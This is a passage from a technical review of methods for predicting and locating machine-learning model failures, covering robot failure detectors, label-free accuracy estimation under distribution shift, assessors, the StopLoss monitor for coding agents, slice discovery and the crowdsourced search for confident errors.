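All of these signals concern a single input, but a robot acts over many seconds, and a warning is most useful before it makes a mistake. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TUG, a failure detector for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each step, it computes a failure score from the model's internal activity. The researchers trained it only on the part of each failed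 attempt before the failure began, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure rather than the appearance of one that had already happened, such as a dropped bowl. It also predicts the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp.

VLA-TUG raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, which the researchers set with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. The user chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum share β of failures to catch in time. The procedure tests candidate thresholds on a separate set of attempts and keeps only those shown to meet both limits with 90% confidence. If no threshold qualifies, the detector is not certified.

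The researchers calibrated the detector in 14 simulated runs. They held out individual tasks in three runs, new combinations of familiar elements in another three, and a different skill in each of the remaining eight. The procedure did not certify 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target.

| | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Certified runs in which the false-alarm bound held | all | 40–86% |
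| Certified runs in which the early-detection bound held | all | 57–90% |

The ranges cover different targets. The guarantee requires the calibration attempts and later attempts to be exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same mix and could be swapped without affecting the statistics. A new task breaks this condition. A widely used alternative kept to its false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs on unseen tasks. Because there were so few runs, Podolinsky and colleagues describe these shares as trends rather than precise rates.

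If a fraction π of all attempts fail, the two bounds also imply a minimum probability that an alarm is followed by, or coincides with, a real failure:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With α = 20% and β = 60%, the minimum share of alarms that are correct is 56% for a robot that fails in 30% of attempts but only 14% for one that fails in 5%. So a detector could meet both bounds on a fairly reliable robot and still give mostly false alarms.

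Early detection also weakened on less familiar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, a measure on which random alarms would score about 20%. In simulation, VLA-TUG scored 67.8% on seen tasks and 39.0% on tasks that required a skill absent from training. On a real robot, it scored 47.6% on seen tasks and 25.8% on unseen ones.

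## Estimating errors before the correct answers are known

A hospital considering buying a cancer classifier has thousands of scans but few confirmed diagnoses to test it against. Specialists would have to label the scans, and for some diseases the correct answer becomes clear only years later. The hospital would therefore like to use unlabelled scans to estimate how accurate the classifier will be on its patients overall, and whether it will be right about a particular patient.

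### Average thresholded confidence

A simple way to estimate accuracy on new data is to average the model's confidence. If the highest class probability averages 85% across the new inputs, the estimate is 85%. The estimate is too high when the model is overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, found that average confidence differed from the true accuracy by about 18 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, or 6 points after temperature scaling.

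They proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead. It requires a trained classifier, some labelled examples held back from training, and unlabelled inputs from the new setting:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the labelled examples. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 right, or 90%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 90% of those examples exceed. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. Count how many of the new inputs exceed 0.62. If 7,000 of 10,000 do, predict an accuracy of 70%.

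The threshold does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Some answers above it are wrong and some below it are right. In the labelled data these two groups are the same size, because of how step 2 sets the threshold, so they cancel out. In the new data they may not:

predicted accuracy − true accuracy = P(above threshold and wrong) − P(below threshold and right)

Suppose 1,400 of the 7,000 confident answers are wrong and 1,200 of the other 3,000 are right. The true accuracy is then 68%, close to the estimate of 70%. But if 3,500 of the confident answers are wrong and only 300 of the others are right, the true accuracy is 38%. The estimate is still 70% because the confidence scores are the same in both cases.

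The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. All figures are after temperature scaling. The ATC figures use the entropy of the class probabilities as the confidence score. In the disagreement column, the estimated error rate is the share of inputs on which two networks with different random seeds disagree.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
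|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions about whether to use a model. The large errors occurred when the new data contained kinds of animal or object missing from the training data, such as a new breed within the class "dog".

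Garg and colleagues also analysed a simplified problem resembling the tank story, in which a classifier relies partly on a feature that always indicates the class and partly on one that only tends to accompany it, as sunshine accompanied the tanks. They proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly however much the link between the second feature and the class strengthens or weakens. But it can overestimate accuracy if the clearest examples of the dependable feature disappear from the new data. The proof also requires the classifier to give the dependable feature some weight, so it does not cover a network that has learned to use only the sunshine.

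### Why no method works for every shift

Estimating a model's errors without the correct answers always requires an assumption about how the new data differ from the labelled data. Suppose a classifier predicts lung disease whenever a scan shows a certain spot. In the labelled data, half the patients are ill, and the spot appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, the spot appears in 84% of scans, up from 60%. There are at least three possible explanations for this increase.

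| Why there are more spots | What has stayed the same | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The disease is more common | How often ill and healthy patients have spots | 88% |
| More people have spots, for instance because of their work | The chance of illness for a patient with a spot, and for one without | 77% |
| A different scanner adds spots to images of healthy lungs | How common the disease is, and how often ill patients have spots | 56% |

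The unlabelled scans are identical in all three cases, so no calculation on them can show which accuracy is correct. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and its labels and of the new inputs, someone can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions determine the probability of every label for every new input. Those probabilities would also let them build the best possible classifier for the new setting, so in general estimating accuracy is as hard as solving the original problem.

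Researchers call the first explanation label shift and the second covariate shift. Each allows a correct estimate if it is true. Under covariate shift, for example, an analyst can give each labelled example a weight:

weight of *x* = (how common *x* is in the new data) / (how common *x* was in the old data)

In the lung example, scans with a spot get a weight of 0.84/0.60 = 1.4 and scans without one get 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. The weighted accuracy is 77%, which is correct in the second case and wrong in the other two. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume covariate shift. It studies shifts in which the population and data quality change together, as they would if the new hospital had different patients and a different scanner.

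A small labelled sample avoids the problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines lists of labels that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability. It concludes that unlabelled inputs may be enough if someone has verified what kind of shift has occurred, but that an unrestricted shift requires labels from the new setting. Estimating accuracy alone can take only a few hundred labels. If specialists label 400 scans chosen at random and the classifier gets 80% right, the 95% margin is about 4 percentage points, whatever the shift. ATC's errors on new kinds of animal were much larger. Unlabelled estimates are more useful when labels arrive late, or when the data change so often that each labelled sample soon goes out of date.

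### Agreement-on-the-line

Another method compares many models. Earlier research found that when many models are tested on the same two datasets, one familiar and one new, their accuracies on the two often lie close to a straight line. A developer who knew this line could use a model's accuracy on the familiar data to estimate its accuracy on the new data, but drawing the line seems to require labels for the new data.

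Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. The agreement between two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, right or wrong, so it needs no labels. When accuracies lay on a line, the agreements of pairs of neural networks lay on nearly the same one. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect several networks trained for the task.
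2. Measure each pair's agreement on the familiar data and on the new data.
3. Convert these shares with Φ⁻¹, which turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), and fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b*.
4. For each network, apply the same line to its known accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + *b*

For CIFAR-10.1, a dataset made by repeating the original CIFAR-10 collection process, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a converted value of 1.645. The line maps this to about 1.205, which corresponds to 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

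Baek and colleagues also used a refined version that accounts for each network's own agreements on the new data. The table compares its average error with ATC's. R² measures how closely the agreements follow a line, and equals 1 when they lie exactly on it.

| New data | R² of the agreement line | Error from agreement (points) | Error from ATC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
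| ImageNetV2, a repeat of ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The method's estimates in the last two rows were poor, but a developer could have known to distrust them from the R² of the agreement line, which also requires no labels. ATC gives no comparable warning. The method also doesn't require a large collection of models. With saved copies from different stages of one training run, its average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

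Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match, and they do not match for other types of model, such as random forests. Researchers have observed the match only on the shifts they have tried, so the impossibility result still applies. Networks that had all learned "sunshine" would agree on their mistakes, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise while predictions are consistently wrong.

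### Shifts that defeat the estimates

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was 0.95 for ATC and 0.99 for the agreement method. On tissue slides from another hospital, it was 0.30 for ATC and −0.64 for the agreement method, so a hospital that used the agreement method to choose between models would tend to pick a worse one.

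The estimation methods did worst on groups that are exceptions to a coincidental pattern in the training data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most of the blond people in the training set are women, so models tend to confidently label blond men "not blond". No method reached a correlation of 0.7 on blond men, and two scored below −0.8. The problem did not appear when Yu and colleagues tested subgroups that did not involve a misleading pattern. The estimates therefore seem to fail because of the pattern rather than because the group is small or specific.

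Other recent results are mixed. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) used agreement to choose between models that classify blood cells. The agreement scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the models' true performance, compared with 0.27 for accuracy on the original data. That test had equal numbers of each cell type, and the study did not test the scores on the uneven mixes found in real patients. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) found that, on some real datasets, both ATC and disagreement between models greatly overestimated the accuracy of networks that classify linked items, such as products bought together.

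A strong linear relation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data can hide a large group of examples for which the relation is reversed. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on images from a hospital system not used in training. Across all 71,433 images, models that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on the new data, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for the subset of a given size with the lowest correlation and checked the result on models not used in the search. In a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60.

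A model can score higher overall and still do worse for most patients. Suppose model A scores higher than model B on familiar data. On 77% of the new images, A gets 70% right and B gets 72%, but on the remaining 23%, A gets 95% and B only 60%. Overall, A scores about 76% and B about 69%. In the real data, models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs.

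The researchers searched for such subsets but did not find large ones everywhere. In one collection of drawings and photographs, the only one they found contained 6% of the images. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images showed almost no correlation, so the subsets the researchers found were not simply the hardest images. A related paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that the straight line appears because popular benchmarks leave out the shifts in misleading coincidences that would break it. If so, the good results in Baek's table are little evidence of how well errors can be estimated under the shifts that matter most for safety.

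### Assessors

An accurate estimate for a whole dataset still leaves open which answers are wrong. An assessor is a second model that predicts whether a first model will succeed on a particular input. To build one, a developer runs the first model on many tasks with known answers and records each result as 1 for success or 0 for failure. These results are the training labels. The assessor's input is a description of the task, sometimes with the model's answer or information about the model, and its output is a probability:

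*g*(*x*) ≈ P(the model succeeds on *x*)

The developer then scores the assessor on tasks it was not trained on, for example by how well it ranks successes above failures. Unlike a confidence score, an assessor learns from actual failures. It can also make its prediction before the first model runs. But the assessor is itself a learned model, and it may have few failures to learn from. If the first model is right 99% of the time, 10,000 labelled tasks include only 100 failures, and many different rules may fit those 100.

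*Responsible Model Deployment via Model-Agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2023) describes Risk Advisor, an assessor that works with any trained classifier without access to the classifier's internals. It gives each input a risk score and estimates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when a scan is so blurred that experts would disagree about it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the training data contained no scans from children.

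The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. More training data from children would reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but more blurred scans would not make a blurred scan readable, so the hospital should repeat the scan or ask a specialist. Lahoti and colleagues report that Risk Advisor predicted failures reliably and outperformed strong alternatives in all the scenarios they tested. In Jaeger's comparison of confidence scores for image classifiers, separating the two kinds of uncertainty had no clear benefit, so the distinction may be more useful for choosing a remedy than for catching errors.

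PredictaBoard, a benchmark that Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores a language model and an assessor as a pair. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the benchmark measures how many tasks the assessor has to reject to keep errors below it. Suppose the limit is 5%. One model is right 90% of the time, but its failures look random, so the assessor cannot find any group of tasks that is safe to accept. Another is right only 80% of the time, but its assessor predicts every failure. The user can give the second model 80% of the tasks with no errors and the first model none, even though the first has the higher average score.

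An assessor may rely on superficial features of its training tasks and fail on new ones. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to avoid this by describing tasks more generally. They wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, such as kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and used a language model to rate each question on every scale. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. An assessor trained on the ratings predicts success on individual questions. Across 15 language models and 63 tasks, it predicted better than assessors that used the questions' text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

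Ratings like these probably work on unfamiliar tasks because a chemistry question in a new format, for example, may still require the same level of chemistry knowledge. But they can only help predict a failure if one of the scales measures its cause. Two questions with identical ratings get identical predictions, even if a model consistently gets one right and the other wrong.

### Language models judging their own answers

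The simplest evidence of whether a language model's answer is correct is the probability the model assigns to it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested how well this probability identifies correct answers after a change in the prompt, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Results ranged from 0.93 when prompts became longer to 0.49 when the researchers rephrased a template in the same task. Methods that used the internal features responsible for the model's answers were much more robust, and one of them gave the best result in 8 of 10 tests. A model's internal features may therefore contain information about its errors even when the probability it assigns to its answer does not reflect it.

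Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, provide a harder test. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix bugs in real software, where hidden tests decide whether the fix works. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 short extracts from runs by the same two models and asked for the probability that each run would fail.

The researchers measured the predictions by AUC (another name for AUROC), so guessing again scores 0.5. They compared extracts from points where the agents had spent similar amounts, to prevent long runs from distorting the result. On two sets of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.600 and 0.639 on its own runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.602 and 0.598, all only modestly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, scored 0.747 and 0.695 on Sonnet's runs, so general ability helped more here than being the model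 that produced the runs. However, the extracts covered only the three latest steps, and a model with its full working memory might judge itself better.

### StopLoss

Liang and colleagues also trained their own monitor, StopLoss, which works much like an assessor but makes its predictions while the agent is running:

1. Collect finished runs and record whether each fix passed its tests. The training set covered 4,867 tasks.
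2. Cut each run into short windows, each containing the step number and the three latest actions with their results.
3. Label every window from a failed run "abort". Label windows from successful runs "continue", or "deliver" at the last two steps.
4. Train a small language model to predict the label. Its probability for "abort", compared with the other two words, is the failure score.
5. During a new run, average the scores of five such models at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and stop the run if the average reaches a threshold.

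At step 5, StopLoss had an AUC of 0.642 and 0.645 on the two sets of tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, so it correctly ranks a run that will fail against one that will succeed about 64% of the time. The same small models scored 0.494 and 0.450 before training, so nearly all of this ability came from training on past outcomes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the scores were 0.604 and 0.645, although the monitor had trained only on runs by GPT models.

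The researchers set the threshold so that StopLoss would stop at most 5% of successful runs in a separate calibration set. The two sets of tasks are SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

| Tasks and agent | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
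| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

On the Pro tasks, StopLoss wrongly stopped nearly 28% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs, more than five times the target. Its AUC was almost the same on both sets of tasks, so it still ranked runs about as well, but the threshold no longer kept wrongful stops near the target rate. This may be partly because successful runs were longer on Pro, which gave each one more chances to cross the threshold.

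Whether such a monitor is good enough depends on its purpose. Write *g* for the share of running costs it saves, *m* for its own cost as a share of those running costs, and *r* for the share of successes it wrongly stops. The cost per solved task falls only if

*g* > *m* + *r*

Claude Opus 5 ranked failures on the Verified tasks far better than StopLoss did. But monitoring with Claude Opus 5 added 44.9% to the running costs and saved only 16.0%, so each solved task cost about a third more. StopLoss cost 44 cents for all 425 runs, so it could save money even by stopping only 6 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 119 failing runs. A monitor that missed the other 113 would be of little use if the failures were dangerous rather than just expensive.

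### Reliability on easy questions

People often use a model's average benchmark score to predict whether it will succeed. For example, a model that scores 97% on easy questions seems safe to use for easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation on 18 models with 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times.

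They report ordinary accuracy on one try, and also the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four questions four times. If it got *c* of its six attempts at a question right, the probability that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A single error in six attempts lowers this from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The researchers multiply the four results to get the score for the family.

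The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% on whole families. Models also differed more on families, where Claude Opus 5.5 was 29.4 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 6.6 points on one try.

The average score cannot predict these figures, because it does not show how the errors are distributed. The table shows what an accuracy of 97% could mean.

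| How the 3% of errors fall | Chance of getting all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| At random on every attempt | 61% |
| Always on the same questions, scattered across families | 89% |
| Always on every question in the same few families | 97% |

The best models were slightly below the second row. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt, and the other half from questions it sometimes answered correctly. Testers can find the consistent failures by asking each question once, but they need repeated attempts to find the occasional ones.

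Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so their results don't measure failure rates in everyday use. The results still show that failures are hard to forecast from similar cases, because a model's failure on one question was only weak evidence that it would fail on the variants, which require the same skill. For each of the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. An assessor that rated questions by their demands would probably give all four the same chance of success.

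Human difficulty was no better at predicting the models' errors. Questions that all four human testers answered correctly were no easier for the models than questions that one tester got wrong. Across question types, the models tended to do better where people did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model difficulty. People made the most errors on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but they counted objects easily, which the models often got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a developer can at least predict that a question about a picture is riskier than one about text.

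The failures of other models may be the most useful predictor. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants combined had only 11. A developer with labelled results from one model could use them to find questions that the next model is likely to get wrong. Shared failures also make it harder to check one company's model with another's, because the two are more likely to fail on the same question than you would expect from their average scores.

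## Finding and describing the regions where a model fails

Several methods try to find whole regions of inputs where a model fails and describe in words what those inputs have in common, which a list of questions the model is likely to get wrong does not show. Developers can look for these regions in labelled test data, in new inputs that people or programs propose, or in the situations a simulator can produce.

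### Slice discovery

A slice is a subgroup of inputs that share a describable property, such as photographs taken at night. If the data include the time of day, anyone can calculate the model's error rate on night photographs. Slice discovery methods search for slices that nobody has labelled.

Suppose a model makes 500 errors on 10,000 test images, an error rate of 5%. The test set includes 50 images of snowy streets, and the model gets 20 of them wrong. The error rate on this slice is 40%, but fixing all 20 errors would only lower the overall error rate from 5.0% to 4.8%, a change smaller than the usual margin for sampling error. The slice would matter much more to a customer who often drives in snow.

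Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method that requires a labelled test set and the model's predictions on it, but no access to the model's internals. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. For photographs, Domino uses a network called CLIP, which also embeds text in the same space, so a picture of a snowy street should lie near the words "snowy street".
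2. **Slice.** Domino sorts the inputs into groups with similar embeddings, similar true classes and similar predictions.
3. **Describe.** It averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches what is left. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of bird pictures might simply be "bird".

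The slicing step uses a mixture model, which represents each group *j* as a cloud of points with its own typical classes and predictions. Write *z* for an input's embedding, *y* for its true class and *ŷ* for the predicted class. The input's fit to group *j* is

fit_j = P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ

where P(*j*) is the share of inputs in the group. Domino adjusts the groups to maximise the sum, over all inputs, of log(Σ_j fit_j).

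The constant γ determines how much the classes and predictions count compared with the position. Suppose a bird classifier is tested on two groups of sky pictures, A and B. In each group, 90% of the pictures contain no bird, but the classifier reports a bird in 80% of group A and only 5% of group B. It then wrongly reports a bird in a new picture of an empty sky, which fits both groups equally well by position. With γ = 1, the picture fits group A 16 times better than group B, and with γ = 2, 256 times better. With γ = 0, it fits both equally well, so the errors would stay mixed with the correct answers.

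Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they had built, each with a known slice where the model did badly. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a misleading correlation, and others had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and its top-ranked description was the exact name of the slice in 35% of cases. On slices that broke a correlation in ordinary photographs, Domino's slicing step did worse than sorting the inputs by true and predicted class. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

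An earlier method keeps to the model's own view of its inputs. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, used the features in a network's final hidden layer and searched for one compact region with a high average loss. The region has a centre μ and a sharpness τ, and each input *i* with features *x_i* and loss ℓ_i gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

*k_i* = max(1 − τ‖*x_i* − μ‖², 0)

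The search chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, provided that the weights add up to at least a minimum size *S*. Without this minimum, the region could shrink to the single worst input. To find another region, the method reduces the losses in the region it has found and searches again.

In a model that classified product reviews as positive or negative, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. A list of the reviews with the highest losses would not have revealed this, because nearly all of those reviews were mislabeled. The results on chest X-rays and question answering were more ambiguous.

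The minimum size also limits what the method can find. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set it to 2% of the data because smaller regions had no visible theme. In a test set of 10,000 images, a region that covered the 50 snowy streets would have to include at least 150 other images. If the model failed on those at its usual rate, the region's error rate would be about 14%, and the snow would be harder to notice.

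A network's own features may also lack the information that distinguishes its failures. In one case, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats and aeroplanes. In the Domino tests on ordinary photographs, embeddings from separate networks worked much better than the classifier's own features. The difference was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading correlation, presumably because its features then had to represent the misleading property.

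Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, represent a failure mode as a direction instead of a region. For each class, they fit a flat boundary in CLIP's space that separates the images the model got right from those it got wrong. The direction at right angles to this boundary runs from easy images to hard ones. They tested this on a model trained to classify faces as old or young, on data in which most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images the method flagged as likely errors.

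The boundary's accuracy on held-out images also indicates how consistent the failures are. If no flat boundary can separate errors from correct answers, the class may have no simple failure mode, or it may have several that lie in different directions. An image generator that accepts CLIP embeddings can turn the direction into difficult images that were not in the test set.

Two slices with the same error rate may need different repairs. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses models that first predict named concepts, such as "wings" or "water", and then predict the class from those concepts. This separates slices where the model gets a concept wrong from slices where it gets every concept right but the combination was rare in its training data. The method may work less well when the list of concepts is incomplete, which is likely for failures nobody has thought of.

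### Whether slices lead people to correct beliefs

A slice is a set of examples, and someone still has to work out what it implies about other inputs. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. The researchers trained an image model to detect everyday objects and chose five of them (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and four random samples of the model's errors as a baseline.

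The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw the top 20 images from each of 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced the slices. For each slice, the participant described a group on which the model did badly and marked the images that matched the description. This gave 180 descriptions, three for each slice.

The researchers then searched the wider test set for up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy on that object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

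| Source of the 20 images | Average number that matched the description | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot had significantly more matching images than the random errors did, but only Domino's slices led to correct descriptions statistically significantly more often than the random errors. The two methods' slices were about equally easy to summarise, but Domino's led to correct descriptions far more often. Across both methods' slices, the number of matching images had almost no relation to whether the description was correct. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images matched, only 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as the overall rate of 61%.

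A slice whose images share an obvious feature can mislead, because the algorithm is designed to group errors together. Suppose 400 of 10,000 test images contain umbrellas and the model gets 20 of those wrong, which is 5%, the same error rate as on the other images. An algorithm could put those 20 errors in a slice with 30 of the umbrella images the model got right. The slice would have an error rate of 40% and every image in it would contain an umbrella, even though umbrellas had nothing to do with the errors.

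Checking such a belief takes only a few dozen new images. On 50 images with umbrellas, chosen without regard to whether the model gets them right, a model with a true error rate of 40% would make about 20 errors, and one with a rate of 5% would make two or three. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let users run such checks and retrieve examples that contradict the users' guesses.

People also disagreed about what the examples in a slice had in common. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one where they agreed that the model missed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) involves people earlier in the process, asking a person whether particular examples belong to a slice while the algorithm is still determining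 the slice's boundaries. This could resolve some of the ambiguity, but the person may also misunderstand the slice.

### Paying people to find confident errors

Slice discovery can find only failures that appear in the labelled test data. That data may not include unknown unknowns, which are inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence and that its developers did not think to test. Systems that flag low-confidence inputs also miss them.

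*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considered a company that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid those pages. Fewer than 1 page in 1,000 contained hate speech. A classifier that labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless pages correctly would miss one hateful page in 20, so a person checking random pages would read about 20,000 to find a single miss. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

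The researchers instead paid people online to submit pages that would fool the classifier. Their first design failed because participants had to wait up to several hours to learn whether a page counted. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, participants mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easier to find, and some cheated by disputing correct decisions. The final version had a separate task for hateful pages that the classifier labeled harmless. It paid a cent for taking part and up to 50 cents for a confirmed error, in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

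For hate speech, the classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that participants submitted, compared with 9% in the company's usual check, which samples pages evenly across levels of confidence. For adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that participants found, the classifier was completely confident that the page was harmless. The errors also seemed to form patterns that a new model could learn.

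These percentages measure how well people search, not how often the classifier fails. Someone who discovers that it misses insults aimed at one group can submit dozens of similar pages, even if such pages are extremely rare. The results also depend on what participants think of. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives them a starting point by showing them a simple rule that approximates the model's confident predictions and challenging them to find counterexamples. Google later ran a public contest, described in Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, that also relied on human intuition to find confident errors on images.

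### Searching with a limited number of labels

A developer with many unlabelled inputs can have a program choose which ones a person should check. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The classifier could learn to use colour alone and confidently label a white dog "cat".

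Their method first collects the inputs that the model confidently assigned to one important class, such as "cat". It divides these into groups with similar features and confidence, each with a short description. It then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts. A person labels one input from each group, and after that the program keeps choosing the group with the highest score. Leaving out the cost of labels and an adjustment for groups that are running out of inputs, the score is

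score = share of labelled inputs that were errors + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the total number of labels so far and *n* is the number from this group. The square root is large for groups with few labels, so the program keeps exploring them.

Suppose a person has labelled 20 inputs from group A and found 10 errors, and labelled 5 from group B and found 1. The scores are 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B, so the program chooses B despite its lower error rate. Once both groups have 20 labels, with 10 errors in A and 4 in B, the scores are 1.11 and 0.81, and the program returns to A.

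On real photographs of cats and dogs, the program used most of its labels on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and few on white cats, which the model had learned correctly. The method did better than checking the least confident predictions or the inputs farthest from the training data. However, the reward counts errors, so finding a hundred misclassified white chihuahuas scores higher than finding one example each of ten different failures, even though a developer would learn much more from the ten.

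Lakkaraju and colleagues explicitly assume that confident errors cluster together and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. If errors are scattered, or if the features omit whatever causes them, the method can do no better than random checking. It also searches only the inputs the developer has collected, so it would not find the white dogs if those inputs included no photographs of them.

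### Test cases written by language models

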